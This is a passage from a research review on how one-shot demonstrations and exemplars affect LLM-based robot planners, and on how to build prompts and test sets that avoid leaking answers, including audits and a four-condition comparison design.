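| Set up a laboratory machine | 5/10 | 8/10 | 2 | 0 |
| Build a pyramid of cups | 3/10 | 5/10 | 7 | 4 |
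| Assemble a stool | 3/10 | 4/10 | 2 | 1 |
| Hand over and place dominoes | 3/10 | 7/10 | 6 | 0 |

The success rate rose from 38% to 64%. If the trials were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the increase is about 6 to 43 percentage points. The demonstration probably helped, but 50 trials are too few to measure the effect precisely.

The last two columns suggest that the demonstration helped by preventing timeouts. Without a demonstration, the model often ran out of budget while stuck on an approach that didn't work. There were 13 fewer of these timeouts with it, and 13 more solutions. In the remaining failures, the model wrongly declared the task finished, which happened 12 times in each condition.

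The model's notes support Sharma and colleagues' conclusion that it used the demonstration as a procedure. In what appears to be the domino task, it learned which block was a good one to pick up first and that "six-centimeter spacing supported the full chain". The spacing is part of the solution, so the model no longer had to work it out. But the demonstration helped less with exact placement. On two tasks that require it, success rates were similar across all the methods the researchers tried.

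A text guide can also supply an approach when there is no successful demonstration. The model had failed all five attempts at assembling a gamepad, so Sharma and colleagues had no successful episode to show it. Instead, they had it write a guide from its failures. It then solved the task in three of five new attempts, and in all five after revising the guide. The samples are very small, but they show that a task the model has always failed isn't necessarily beyond it.

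In *Large Multimodal Models for Direct Robot Control*, Zhou, Hou and colleagues (2026) report that a demonstration produced a large gain on a real robot. They tested GPT-6 Astra on five tasks with a two-armed robot, running five trials per task in each condition. They say the demonstration showed "a similar task", so it may not have matched the test task exactly.

| Task | No demonstration | One demonstration |
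|---|---|---|
| Put a block in a bowl | 5/5 | 5/5 |
| Pick up a mango beside a peach | 0/5 | 3/5 |
| Insert a block into a close-fitting cup | 2/5 | 4/5 |
| Pour a cup's contents into a drawer | 2/5 | 5/5 |
| Swap fruit and vegetables on a shelf | 1/5 | 3/5 |
| All tasks | 10/25 (40%) | 20/25 (80%) |

The 95% confidence intervals (Wilson's method, which suits small samples) are 23% to 59% without the demonstration and 61% to 91% with it. The interval for the increase is about 13 to 60 percentage points. Repeated trials of one task tend to succeed or fail together, so the real uncertainty is somewhat larger. Five trials are too few to estimate the benefit for any single task. Even the mango result, a rise from 0/5 to 3/5, has wide intervals of 0% to 43% and 23% to 88%.

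The failures again suggest that the model lacked a workable method. The mango was too long for the gripper to hold lengthwise and the peach blocked a straight descent, so the robot had to turn its gripper and approach at an angle. It never did this successfully without a demonstration. In the pouring task, the model sometimes kept reaching for objects inside the cup that the gripper couldn't grasp. After a demonstration, it poured them out more consistently. In one trial it poured two objects at once, which the demonstration hadn't shown, so it wasn't just replaying the recorded movements.

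Zhou and colleagues also built a simulated benchmark, LIBERO-GeoMotion, whose goals are easy to understand but require awkward movements. In one task, the robot must turn a long bar to fit it through a narrow opening. In another, it must put two mugs into a box with their handles facing specified directions and close the door. The instructions state the desired result but not how to move.

The model succeeded in 4 of 36 scenes without demonstrations (11%, interval 4% to 25%) and in 18 with them (50%, interval 34% to 66%). Success with two mugs rose from zero to four out of four, but the model never put a package in a drawer, with or without demonstrations. The benchmark deliberately makes movement the difficult part, so a demonstration of the movement supplies much of what the test was designed to measure.

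### How the demonstration was written down

The same group tested seven ways of presenting a demonstration. They used five difficult tasks from LIBERO-Plus, a simulated benchmark that varies the camera angle, lighting, object positions and other factors. The demonstrations came from an expert doing the same task in a differently altered scene. Each condition had 50 trials.

| Contents of the demonstration | Success rate |
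|---|---|
| No demonstration | 64% |
| First and last images | 46% |
| A series of images | 64% |
| Written steps | 78% |
| Movements, with first and last images | 66% |
| Movements, with a series of images | 82% |
| Movements, with written steps | 82% |
| Movements, with a series of images and written steps | 86% |

The full demonstration raised success by 22 points, with a confidence interval of about 5 to 38. The 18-point drop with only two images could be chance, as could the 14-point rise with written steps. But the 40-point gap between the two-image and full demonstrations is too large to dismiss as chance. The model and tasks were the same throughout, so how a demonstration is presented can evidently matter as much as whether one is given.

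One episode shows the difference between identifying a goal and knowing how to reach it. The robot had to take a bowl from a drawer, but without a demonstration the model chose a different bowl on top of the cabinet. With a series of images, it chose the right bowl, but the cabinet blocked its grasp. With written steps, it approached from a better direction and placed the bowl successfully. In another task, a microwave door kept blocking the gripper as it tried to grasp a mug from above. Adding the recorded movements led the model to change the angle of the arm.

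In RoboARCade, a text guide also worked as well as a full recording, but only after revision. With a guide it wrote from its successful episode, GPT-6 Astra produced 26 complete solutions in 50 attempts, compared with 19 without any help. After the model revised the guide using the results of those attempts, it solved 32, the same number as with the full recording. The revised guide also drew on the 50 graded practice attempts, so the guide and the recording didn't present the same information.

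### A larger test in which demonstrations lowered success

In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots. Without demonstrations, the model averaged a 22.48% success rate across all 42 tasks, higher than any of the 40 specially trained robot models on the benchmark's public leaderboard. Demonstrations did not improve on this result.

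The demonstration test used 34 of the tasks in ten layouts each. The model had one attempt at each of the 340 task-layout pairs in each condition. The demonstration always showed the same task in another layout. One version of it paired camera images with the gripper's recorded positions, and the other described the same movements in prose.

| Tasks | No demonstration | Images and positions | Text |
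|---|---|---|---|
| All 34 | 78/340 (22.9%) | 61/340 (17.9%) | 44/340 (12.9%) |
| The 15 never solved without a demonstration | 0/150 (0%) | 2/150 (1.3%) | 0/150 (0%) |
| The 19 solved at least once without one | 78/190 (41.1%) | 59/190 (31.1%) | 44/190 (23.2%) |

Because every condition used the same pairs, differences in difficulty can't explain the lower totals. Chance is harder to rule out for the image version, where 48 successes became failures and 31 failures became successes. If demonstrations had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time. With the text version, 52 successes became failures and 18 failures became successes, which would be very unlikely by chance.

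The last row slightly exaggerates the harm. Its 19 tasks were included because the model solved them in the baseline runs, so it probably solved some by luck and would have done worse on them in any second run. The overall totals don't have this problem. Still, Zhang and colleagues reused their earlier results as the baseline instead of rerunning it, so it isn't clear how many of the individual changes were ordinary variation between runs.

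In every condition, the prompt included a "task recipe" from the benchmark's wiki, which described the task and the stages that earn points. For example, the recipe for picking up a named object included the requirement that the robot lift it at least 10 cm. The recipe contained no sequence of actions, so the baseline was still zero-shot, but a demonstration had less to add about the goal.

Zhang and colleagues suggest two reasons for the decline. The model may have understood the tasks already but lacked the precision to complete them, or it may have copied positions that were right only in the demonstrated layout. The second is plausible because the demonstration gave gripper positions as absolute coordinates, and the model had to output absolute coordinates too. A position above a cup in one scene may be above bare table in another. But the experiment didn't separate these explanations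 from the effects of a longer prompt or of the demonstration's format.

Image demonstrations improved the results on 7 of the 34 tasks and worsened them on 12. Text demonstrations improved only one task, "press by number", where success rose from 5/10 to 8/10. With ten attempts per task, many of these differences could be due to chance.

### The same model and benchmark, with a gain

Liu, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *RoboICL*, also tested GPT-6 Astra on RoboDojo, but with their own controller, the software that prepares the model's input and carries out its commands. On ten tasks with five layouts each, one demonstration raised the average progress score from 45.6 to 60.6 out of 100. The score gives partial credit and so can't be compared with Zhang and colleagues' success rates. But Zhang and colleagues also report progress scores for their main zero-shot runs, which makes a comparison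 of the controllers possible:

| Task | Liu and colleagues, no demonstration | Liu and colleagues, one demonstration | Zhang and colleagues, no demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build a tower | 16 | 100 | 16.4 |
| Fold clothes | 4 | 84 | 76.4 |
| Pack objects into a box | 16 | 36 | 11.6 |
| Organise a table | 45 | 50 | 39.5 |
| Put bottles in a bin | 70 | 73 | 35.3 |
| Imitate a sorting sequence | 90 | 90 | 58.9 |
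| Complete a set of mahjong tiles | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Arrange the largest number | 71 | 58 | 68.7 |
| Classify objects | 100 | 71 | 69.0 |
| Classify objects by language | 44 | None available | 46.0 |

Two tasks account for the entire gain. On the other seven tasks that had a demonstration, the average score fell from 56 to 54. The two studies' results therefore differ less than their averages suggest. In both, demonstrations helped on a few tasks and made little difference or did some harm on the rest.

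The clothes-folding result is weak evidence that GPT-6 Astra needed a demonstration. With Zhang and colleagues' controller, it scored 76.4 without one, so the demonstration may mainly have made up for a weakness in the other controller. The tower result is stronger evidence, because both controllers scored about 16 without a demonstration, and Liu and colleagues scored 80.6 with one in a larger test of 50 layouts. The perfect score in the table is less reliable, because building a tower was one of four tasks Liu and colleagues used to choose their settings.

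One of those settings was how to divide the prompt between the demonstration and the model's record of its own actions. Across the four tasks, the average score was 80.25 when the demonstration and the record each had 12 slots, but only 60.75 when the demonstration had 22 and the record had two. A long demonstration can therefore lower the score by leaving too little room for what has happened in the current scene.

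The controllers also differ in ways that could affect how useful a demonstration is. Zhang and colleagues kept only the images from the two most recent turns. Their model chose absolute positions, and the arm could move for up to ten seconds before the model received new images. Liu and colleagues kept images from throughout the episode, and their model returned small changes in position that covered at most one second of movement. They also presented the demonstration in the same format as the model's own history, with images before and after each short series of movements. Copying a small downward movement is safer than copying an absolute position, and the model has more chances to correct it.

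The task recipe probably doesn't explain the difference, because Liu and colleagues also included the benchmark's task description and scoring rules in their prompts.

A broader comparison in *RoboICL* suggests a much larger gain from demonstrations than the evidence supports. Across 30 tasks, the new controller scored 50.6, compared with 26.9 for Zhang and colleagues' zero-shot runs. But the average also rose by 20 points on the eight tasks in the Open category, which had no demonstrations. It rose by 23 to 27 points in the three categories with demonstrations, so changes to the controller could account for most of the improvement.

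Zhou and colleagues also tested GPT-6 Astra on RoboDojo. Their main benchmark runs included demonstrations too, although they describe the results as zero-shot because they hadn't trained the model on the benchmarks. The model succeeded in 26.92% of trials, about four points more than in Zhang and colleagues' runs. But Zhou and colleagues used yet another controller, which let the model check with the simulator whether the task was complete. With ten trials per task, the four-point difference could also be due to chance.

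Liu and colleagues found a clearer benefit on a real robot arm. They tested three tasks, with five trials each: inserting a peg into a hole, folding a towel diagonally and building a small bridge. The average progress score rose from 14.45 without a demonstration to 63.33 with one and 78.89 with three. Without a demonstration, 11 of the 15 trials earned no credit, so there was a lot of room for improvement.

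The remaining failures show the limits of what the model learned from the demonstrations. Even after three demonstrations, the robot inserted the peg in only two of five trials. In the other three, it picked up the peg but stalled at the hole, where the clearance was about 1 mm. It folded the demonstrated towel every time, but its average score fell to 40 with a larger towel, even though the goal was the same. That drop would not have shown up in a test that used only the original towel. Liu and colleagues suggest that the model may have followed the demonstrated motion too closely.

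### One demonstration followed by practice

Most of these agents command the gripper directly. *World In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot Manipulation* (Fang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tests a planner that uses higher-level skills such as grasping and placing. The planner begins with one demonstration per task but then practises in simulation before the test.

The model first reads the demonstration and writes a document about the task. It practises in the demonstrated scene until it succeeds repeatedly, then moves on to other training scenes. When it fails in one of those, the same model, acting as a reviewer, receives a diagnosis based on the simulator's data and revises the document. The researchers then freeze the document and test the planner in scenes it hasn't practised.

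The document may not contain coordinates, and a program rejects any that the model includes. Instructions must refer to parts of objects, such as "approach the handle from the left and grasp at its midpoint". This rules out the most obvious way to copy a layout, but the document still contains a detailed procedure for the task family, which the method is meant to provide.

Using GPT-6.1-Sol, the planner succeeded 83.6% of the time in ordinary scenes and 83.2% in randomised ones on 50 two-armed tasks in the benchmark RoboTwin 2.0, though it had practised only in ordinary scenes. FastWAM, a specially trained robot model, fell from 77.8% to 1.9% when the scenes were randomised. The planner's knowledge of a task evidently didn't depend on how the scene looked.

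These scores combine the effects of the demonstration, the practice and a set of skills the system had built from demonstrations, so they don't show how much seeing the task once helped. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, GPT-6 Astra reached 76.0% on the same benchmark with demonstrations but no practice beforehand. The models and controllers differ too much to attribute the gap to practice.

Fang and colleagues argue that a demonstration from another scene is of limited use because it can't show the robot how its actions will turn out in the current one, and they cite Zhang and colleagues' result as an example. That may be part of the reason but can't be all of it, because Zhou and colleagues got large gains with demonstrations from other scenes and no practice.

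### Why the results differ so much

The choice of tasks does not seem to fully explain why the two studies' results differ. Sharma and colleagues tested only tasks that the model had already solved at least once, but when Zhang and colleagues' results are limited to such tasks, success still falls, from 41.1% to 31.1% with images. A few earlier successes are therefore not enough to predict that a demonstration will help.

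A model that never succeeds at a task without a demonstration may still succeed with one. In LIBERO-GeoMotion, the model solved 12 of 28 scenes with a demonstration, across seven types of task where it had no successes without one. In RoboDojo, however, the 15 tasks with no successes had only 2 in 150 attempts when images were added. The reason for the failures probably matters more. Zhou and colleagues chose tasks with simple goals and awkward movements, where seeing a suitable grasp or rotation could remove the main obstacle. A demonstration is less useful if the model already has the right approach but misses the target by a few millimetres. In the peg task, for example, after three demonstrations the robot picked up the peg in all five trials but inserted it in only two.

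This explanation is based mostly on the researchers' accounts of individual episodes and on fewer timeouts in RoboARCade. No group first sorted its tasks by cause of failure and then tested whether demonstrations helped one kind more than the other.

There is better evidence that the form of the demonstration matters, because Zhou and colleagues varied it while keeping the model, tasks and controller the same. But knowing only that a demonstration uses text or images is not enough to predict the result. Written steps appeared to help in their test, and a written strategy helped in RoboARCade, but a written account of one set of movements lowered success in RoboDojo. Recorded movements with a series of images produced 82% success in LIBERO-Plus, yet a similar combination gave no benefit in RoboDojo. A description of how to approach an object can still apply when the layout changes, whereas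 a record of where the gripper went may have to be reinterpreted at every step.

Precision also depends on the controller. On a RoboDojo task that involves putting a coin into a narrow slot, GPT-6 Astra scored 16 with Zhang and colleagues' controller and no demonstration, and 78 with Liu and colleagues' controller and one demonstration. In a successful episode, the model used the wrist camera to correct the coin's position by a few millimetres at a time. The demonstration gave it the order of the steps, but the model had to base those corrections on images of the current scene.

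## How can prompts and test sets be built so that examples do not contain the answer?

Nearly all the demonstrations in the 2026 robot tests showed the test task in a different layout. To find out whether a planner can work out a task it hasn't been shown, researchers need examples that share less with the test. They can change the objects, the commands, the episodes or the task family, or leave the examples out. Each change blocks only some of the shortcuts.

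### New objects, same procedure

The easiest control is to fill the examples with objects that never appear in the tests, so that a planner can't reuse an object's name or location. Korchemnyi, Onishchenko and colleagues (2025) did this in *HELP* for a household robot whose planner runs on small language models. One part of the planner splits an instruction into subtasks, and another turns each subtask into commands. For the second part, the researchers wrote 30 examples with objects that were unlikely to appear in the tests, so the model had to take each object's location from the instruction.

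The prompt still contains the procedure. In one example, the task is to move a banana from the armchair to the drawer, and the plan is to go to the banana, pick it up, go to the drawer and put it down. Moving an apple between two other places in a test requires the same four commands with new names.

The examples probably matched the tests more closely because of how they were chosen. For each test, software picked the five examples whose sentences were most similar to the instruction, which favours examples with the same kind of request. Every model did better with these than with a fixed set, but choosing examples this way undoes much of the benefit of testing with new objects.

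Korchemnyi and colleagues also scored the sequence of actions separately from the full plan, which helps to show what the model contributed. In one experiment, the prompt contained five examples chosen to suit the task, drawn from the same dataset as the test. When the task was to move one object, the model Vicuna 7B got the sequence of actions right 99% of the time and the full plan, with objects and places, 88% of the time. Repeating the examples' actions would have been enough to score 99% on the sequence. When the task was to move two objects, the scores fell to 60% for the sequence and 34% for the full plan.

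Some errors also look like copying. In tasks that should end with the robot holding an object, planners often put it down anyway, and Korchemnyi and colleagues suggest that the examples likely caused this.

### New commands and new episodes

Researchers can also check that no test command appears among the examples. *Design and Evaluation of LLM Chaining-Based Task Planning* (Da Mota Bruno, Sim and Hagiwara, 2026) tested a planner for RoboCup@Home, a competition for domestic service robots, on 100 random commands from the competition's command generator. None overlapped with the prompt's examples. This check requires only a text search, and it stops a model from repeating the answer to an identical command. But two different commands can have the same plan, such as a request for the cola on the table and a request for the tea in the cabinet.

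In this case, the prompt supplied the plan. The planner sorts commands into 28 categories and loads a ready-made action plan for each one. The plan for fetching an object is to go to its location, search for it, grasp it, return to the person and hand it over. In the main test, the planner took the category from the correct label, so the model didn't have to choose the plan either. The researchers also drew up the categories by studying commands from the same generator.

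With the right plan in the prompt, the models produced a valid sequence of actions for 33% of commands (Qwen2.5-14B), 54% (Cogito-14B) and 88% (Claude Sonnet 4.6). With one longer prompt that mixed rules for many kinds of task, the figures were 7%, 17% and 81%. Da Mota Bruno and colleagues wanted to show that shorter, specialised prompts make service robots more reliable, and supplying the plan is a fair way to do that. But the 88% doesn't measure how often Claude can plan for an unfamiliar command. A low score also doesn't show that a prompt is free of leaks, since Qwen had the plan in its prompt and still failed on most commands.

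Examples can also be drawn from separate episodes. If the test layout never appears in an example, a planner can't succeed just by replaying the example's coordinates. *Spotter* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used this control in a system where a specially trained robot model does the task while a vision-language model watches for errors and plans repairs. In one condition, the vision-language model also received a demonstration from practice episodes, which had different random seeds from the test episodes.

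The software first looked for a demonstration of the same task, preferably one that included a repair, so the procedure could match the test even though the layout didn't. With Qwen as the supervisor and Cosmos Policy as the robot model, the demonstration raised success by 4.2 percentage points on 8 pick-and-place tasks and lowered it by 1.9 points on 16 tasks with doors, drawers and knobs. Overall success barely changed, from 71.7% to 71.8%. With another robot model, π0.5, success rose by 2.0 points on both groups. Each condition had 1,200 episodes, but differences this small could still be chance. Separate seeds take almost no extra effort in simulation, although the demonstration itself more than doubled the amount of text and image data that the supervisor processed.

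### New task families

A stronger control is to take the examples from one set of task families and the tests from another. AGNOSTOS, a simulated benchmark from 2025, has 18 "seen" tasks that supply the demonstrations and 23 "unseen" tasks for testing. In *Exploring the Limits of Vision-Language-Action Manipulation in Cross-task Generalization*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues divided the unseen tasks into two levels. Thirteen share some objects or movements with the seen tasks, and ten are meant to share neither.

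Their planner, built on the language model Qwen2.5-72B, receives 18 demonstrations as text. Each gives an instruction, the objects' positions and the main gripper poses as rows of seven numbers. To choose the demonstrations, the researchers did the following:

1. They trained an image-generating model on 3,600 demonstrations of the seen tasks. From the first camera image and the instruction, it learned to predict how the scene would look at the end.
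2. For each demonstration, they saved the model's numerical representation of the predicted outcome and the instruction.
3. For a new task, they computed the same representation and put the 18 demonstrations with the most similar ones in the prompt, closest first.

| Test tasks | Demonstrations in the prompt | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 18 seen tasks | Same task | 60.4% |
| 13 unseen tasks with some overlap | Selected from seen tasks | 37.6% |
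| 13 unseen tasks with some overlap | Random, from seen tasks | 30.7% |
| 10 unseen tasks meant to have no overlap | Selected from seen tasks | 20.3% |
| 10 unseen tasks meant to have no overlap | Random, from seen tasks | 18.0% |

Selecting the demonstrations helped by about seven points where the tasks overlapped. Where they were not meant to overlap, it helped by two points, which is within the variation between runs. A plausible reason is that selection found demonstrations containing parts of the procedure when such demonstrations were available. If so, careful selection brings back some of the overlap that separating task families removes.

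Across all 23 unseen tasks, the planner succeeded 30.1% of the time, compared with 17.5% for π0, the best of the specially trained robot models. The unseen tasks may be harder, so the fall from 60.4% to 30.1% doesn't measure leakage. A fair comparison would also test the same 23 tasks with matched demonstrations. Every action in AGNOSTOS has the same seven-number format, so missing action names can't explain the fall, though they might explain one in AlfWorld.

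The labels "seen" and "unseen" also need checking task by task. GPT-4o sorted the tasks by comparing their descriptions, and three robotics experts reviewed the result. The planner turned on a lamp 74.7% of the time, and the closest seen task, pushing buttons, is nearly the same procedure. It succeeded 12.7% of the time at closing a fridge, which shares little except the verb with its closest seen task, closing a jar.

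No seen task is similar to unplugging a USB stick, yet the planner succeeded at it 98.7% of the time. Several trained robot models also scored above 90%, so the task is probably easy. Without it, the planner's average on the supposedly unrelated tasks drops from 20.3% to about 12%.

The real-robot tests in the same paper show how a split by task name can fail. Zhou and colleagues tested five tasks, each with demonstrations from the other four in the prompt. But stacking blocks and stacking cups are the same procedure with different objects, as are putting a block in a bin and putting a bottle in a box. Only pushing a button had no similar task in the prompt. A split by family would have kept each pair on the same side of the split, but it would have required more tasks and demonstrations.

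### Leaving the examples out

Researchers can avoid having to choose examples by using none. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM3*, tested a planner that packs boxes into a basket. They used a zero-shot prompt to limit the information the model received about this kind of task. The model proposes actions and positions, conventional software checks whether the arm can carry them out, and the prompt for the next attempt lists any collisions or unreachable positions.

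Even this prompt contains part of a plan. Its example of the output format is a command to pick up a red box, followed by one to place it at x = 0.51, y = 0.02. The example shows that placing follows picking, and it suggests a position. This probably mattered little, because the hard part of packing is finding a different free position for every box. In a separate test, the researchers fixed the order of the actions and asked only for the positions of four blocks. The model took 10.8 attempts on average, compared with 109.6 for choosing random positions inside the basket. One sample position can't explain that difference. In a kitchen task where the difficulty is ordering the actions, a similar example could give away much more.

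Instructions can also contain hints, especially if researchers revise them after watching the model fail. Kwon and colleagues' zero-shot prompt for everyday tasks contains no solved tasks and no mention of the test tasks, but it does include advice, such as to describe the shape of a movement before computing it and to decide which part of an object to hold. The researchers added this advice to address failures they had noticed, and they measured its effect by removing parts of the prompt and rerunning five tasks.

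According to the published lists, all five are also among the 30 test tasks. Two of them, opening a bottle cap and moving a pan, are also among the ten "unseen" tasks on which the zero-shot prompt scored 46.0% and the best prompt with examples scored 34.0%. No example showed any of the ten, but the researchers had already used these two to assess the zero-shot prompt. Two tasks out of ten can contribute up to 20 percentage points to a score. The advice is general enough that the effect may be small, but it would be cleaner to develop the prompt on tasks that are not in the test.

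A planner tested "zero-shot" can still have had a lot of prior help. In Spotter's zero-shot condition, the supervisor drew on a library of 77 lessons that GPT had written after retrying practice episodes. One lesson is to grasp a long object, such as a cola bottle, in the middle. Li and colleagues removed details that applied only to one scene, such as the angle of a rotation, but the lessons still give advice learned from this kind of task.

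The other weakness of a zero-shot test is that a model may fail because it doesn't know the required format. Kwon and colleagues measured how often each model's output could run on the robot, after up to three chances to correct it. GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus produced runnable output every time, Gemini 1.0 Pro 88% of the time, Claude 2 68% and Llama 2 36%. So Llama 2 couldn't have completed more than 36% of the tasks, however well it planned. These are old models, but the same problem can affect any small model run on a robot's own computer.

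### An example that teaches only the format

A format-only exemplar shows the output format and action names but nothing about how to solve the test task. The simplest way to write one is to make its task pure transcription. Here is one for a robot at a table, followed by a test task:

```
A one-armed robot works at a table. Its gripper is empty.
Actions: pick(object), place(object, location), turn_over(object)
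Rules: The gripper holds one object at a time. To place an object, the
  robot must be holding it. pick and turn_over need an empty gripper.
Example task (format only, not a plan the robot can run):
  write "place A at B", "turn over C" and "pick up D" as commands
Example output: [place(A, B), turn_over(C), pick(D)]
Objects: yellow ball, white ball, purple ball, black cube,
  bowl (upside down)
Task: put every round object in the bowl
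Plan:
```

The correct plan has seven steps and starts with turning over the bowl. Substituting names can't turn the example into that plan or any other working plan, because the example starts by placing an object the robot isn't holding. The example also uses letters instead of object names, so the model has no object names to reuse.

Even when the examples don't contain the answer, the rest of the prompt can give it away. If turn_over appears in the list of actions only when a bowl is upside down, the list reveals the difficult step. Every test task should therefore have the same list, including actions it doesn't need. The rules teach preconditions, so they should be identical in every condition researchers compare, including those with ordinary examples.

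Examples for a planner that returns coordinates need more care, because realistic numbers may happen to give a useful position. The example can use letters in place of the numbers and state the permitted range of each one. Following the same approach, the box-packing prompt would show "pick" and "place" with different boxes and no real coordinates.

A format-only exemplar takes little work to write, since one is enough for each robot controller. The main risk is that a weak model may copy the impossible order. Researchers can check for this by shuffling the three commands and seeing whether the plans change.

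### Varying shape, number and reasoning separately

Besides controlling the prompt, researchers can generate test tasks that differ from an example in known ways. If a test changes the shapes, the number of objects and the reasoning all at once, researchers can't tell which change caused a failure.

Suppose the prompt contains the earlier exemplar, in which the robot puts two balls in a bowl because they are round. A test can keep or change each of the exemplar's three features, which gives eight kinds of test. Every scene below has a bowl and six other objects, so the total number of objects does not reveal how many the robot should move.

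| Instruction | Objects to move | Objects to leave | What differs from the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put every round object in the bowl | 2 balls | 4 cubes | Nothing |
| Put every round object in the bowl | 3 balls | 3 cubes | Number |
| Put every square object in the bowl | 2 cubes | 4 balls | Shape |
| Put every square object in the bowl | 3 cubes | 3 balls | Shape and number |
| Put every object over 200 g in the bowl | 2 heavy balls | 2 light balls, 2 light cubes | Reasoning |
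| Put every object over 200 g in the bowl | 3 heavy balls | 1 light ball, 2 light cubes | Reasoning and number |
| Put every object over 200 g in the bowl | 2 heavy cubes | 2 light cubes, 2 light balls | Reasoning and shape |
| Put every object over 200 g in the bowl | 3 heavy cubes | 1 light cube, 2 light balls | All three |

The weight tasks include light objects of the same shape as the heavy ones, because otherwise a planner could pass by sorting by shape without comparing weights. Every object list, including the one in the example, should give weights, so that the presence of weights doesn't signal a new rule. Each list should also be in random order, or a planner might pass too often by taking the first two balls.

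With 25 layouts of each kind, testing one prompt takes 200 episodes, and each additional feature with two possible values doubles that number. Moving three objects also takes more steps than moving two, so some of the drop would occur with any prompt. Running the same tasks with a format-only exemplar gives an estimate of that part of the drop.

### Pairs of scenes that need different answers

A planner that repeats its example can be right whenever the test happens to need the same plan. Minimal pairs remove this advantage. The two scenes in each pair differ in only one quantity, which changes the right answer.

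*DominoBench* (Ferrara, 2026) contains 427 such pairs, built to test whether models can predict a chain reaction from a picture. The scenes contain balls, ramps, seesaws, dominoes and people who may be hit. In one pair, a ball drops into a bucket on one arm of a seesaw. If the counterweight on the other arm is 1.25 grid squares wide, the seesaw tips and its spikes hit a person, but if the counterweight is 1.50 squares wide, it doesn't tip and the person survives.

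DominoBench pairs scenes in which only one person's fate differs, and the model has to predict who dies in each. A model that gives the same answer to both scenes is right about that person exactly half the time but never gets the whole pair right. Claude Opus 5.5 was right about that person in 61% of scenes but predicted every outcome correctly in both scenes for only 16% of pairs. GPT-6 Astra scored 75% and 39%. In the full benchmark, four Claude models gave identical answers to both scenes in 50% to 69% of pairs. DominoBench's prompts contain no solved examples, so these models weren't copying one, but the same scoring would expose a planner that was.

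In a pair of test scenes for a robot, each scene could have a small cup with a 7 cm opening, a large cup with a 10 cm opening and a ball, with the instruction to put the ball in the smallest cup that it fits into. The ball is 6 cm wide in one scene and belongs in the small cup. In the other it is 8 cm wide and belongs in the large cup. Whichever cup the example uses, copying it solves only one of the two scenes. If the instruction only asked for a cup that the ball fits into, the large cup would be correct in both scenes, and the pair would not detect a planner that copied the large cup from the example.

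The right answer must also be reliable. Ferrara reran each simulation with finer time steps and slightly different friction and bounciness, and rejected the pair if any figure's fate changed. Ferrara also removed 73 of 500 pairs because a death depended on contact with a figure's surrounding margin, which a model couldn't see in the picture. Building the set took about 11 hours on one machine, and the generator can use new random seeds to replace the existing pairs if they end up in training data.

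Minimal pairs can show that a planner copied the example's plan, but not that it copied the method. If the example's reasoning trace compares the width of a ball with the opening of a cup, the same comparison solves both scenes. In DominoBench, when the prompt included the deciding calculation and the numbers it needed, the four Claude models' accuracy on the deciding person rose from 57–61% to 82–86%. Some of those numbers, such as speeds, can't be read from a picture, so the method alone would probably have helped less. To test whether a planner can find the method on its own, researchers need to combine minimal pairs with an example that shows only the format or comes from another task family.

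### An audit to run before testing

Most leaks are easier to find before the test than to explain afterwards. The following checks need little more than the prompts, the test tasks and their correct plans:

1. Freeze the prompt. List every task that anyone used while writing it, and take those tasks out of the test set.
2. Generate and save the full prompt for every test task. If software selects the examples, do this after the selection.
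3. Search each prompt for names, coordinates and sentences that also appear in the test task or its solution.
4. Run the template-copy baseline on every combination of example and test task that occurs. Then remove the object names from the plans and look for shared sequences of actions.
5. Read the closest matches, including reasoning traces, format samples and general advice. Mark any difficult step that the prompt supplies.
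6. Give each model 20 random lists of actions to write as commands. A model that can't do this will fail for reasons unrelated to planning.
7. For each minimal pair, run the correct plan for one scene in the other. If it succeeds, discard the pair.

Researchers can keep tasks that fail the third, fourth or fifth check, label them as tasks with a matched example, and report the success rate on them separately.

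## How can the effect of a leaking example be measured?

To measure how much a leaking example raised the success rate, researchers have to run the same tasks with different examples and compare the results. An audit of the prompt can find the leak but can't measure its effect, because the model may have ignored the leaked steps or been able to plan the task without them.

Most studies compare too few kinds of prompt to measure the effect of a leaking example. The AlfWorld experiments compared matched with mismatched exemplars, and most of the robot tests of 2026 compared a matched demonstration with none. *From Egocentric Human Video to Robot Manipulation* (2026) recommends testing matched, mismatched and absent context with the same version of a robot model. That is better, but researchers also need a fourth prompt, with a format-only exemplar, to separate what an exemplar teaches about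 the output format from what it gives away about the task.

### Four prompts for the same tasks

In the full design, the planner attempts every test task under four conditions:

| Condition | Exemplar in the prompt | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | None | S0 |
| Format-only | Shows how to write commands but contains no working plan | Sf |
| Matched | A solved task from the same family as the test | Sm |
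| Mismatched | A solved task from another family | Sx |

Everything else stays the same, including the model, the layout of each task, the list of actions and the rules. The list of actions is essential, because missing commands were the main problem with the AlfWorld results.

Three differences between the success rates measure what the exemplars do:

```
format benefit           = Sf - S0
task-information benefit = Sm - Sf
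misdirection cost        = Sf - Sx
```

The format benefit is what the planner gains from seeing how to write its answer. It can be large even when the prompt already describes the format. *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026), a study of models that process sound, measured how often answers followed the required format. Adding one example to the prompt raised this rate from 66.80% to 97.98% for one model and from 60.12% to 98.58% for another, while Gemini 2.5 Flash reached 98.68% with no example. Models that followed the format did not necessarily do well on the task itself.

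The task-information benefit is what the planner gains from an exemplar that resembles the test, beyond any help with format. Leakage raises it, but so does any other useful information in the exemplar, such as a precondition missing from the rules. The benefit also depends on how much the rest of the prompt explains. *How Should Agents Read Demonstrations?* (2026), which tested agents that operate a computer, found that demonstrations didn't help when the task description was precise.

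The misdirection cost is how much worse the planner performs when its exemplar comes from the wrong family. It is a net figure, because a mismatched exemplar can mislead the model in one respect and help it in another. A negative value means the help outweighed the harm.

The gap that studies usually report, between matched and mismatched exemplars, combines the task-information benefit with the misdirection cost:

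```
Sm - Sx = (Sm - Sf) + (Sf - Sx)
```

A 30-point gap could therefore come entirely from task information in the similar example or entirely from misdirection by a bad one. In the first case, the planner needs a similar example to do well. In the second, it does just as well with no solved task, and the gap exists only because the bad example makes its plans worse.

### A worked example with 200 tasks

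Here are invented results for a planner that attempts the same 200 tasks under each condition:

| Condition | Tasks solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 80 | 40% |
| Format-only | 110 | 55% |
| Matched | 160 | 80% |
| Mismatched | 90 | 45% |

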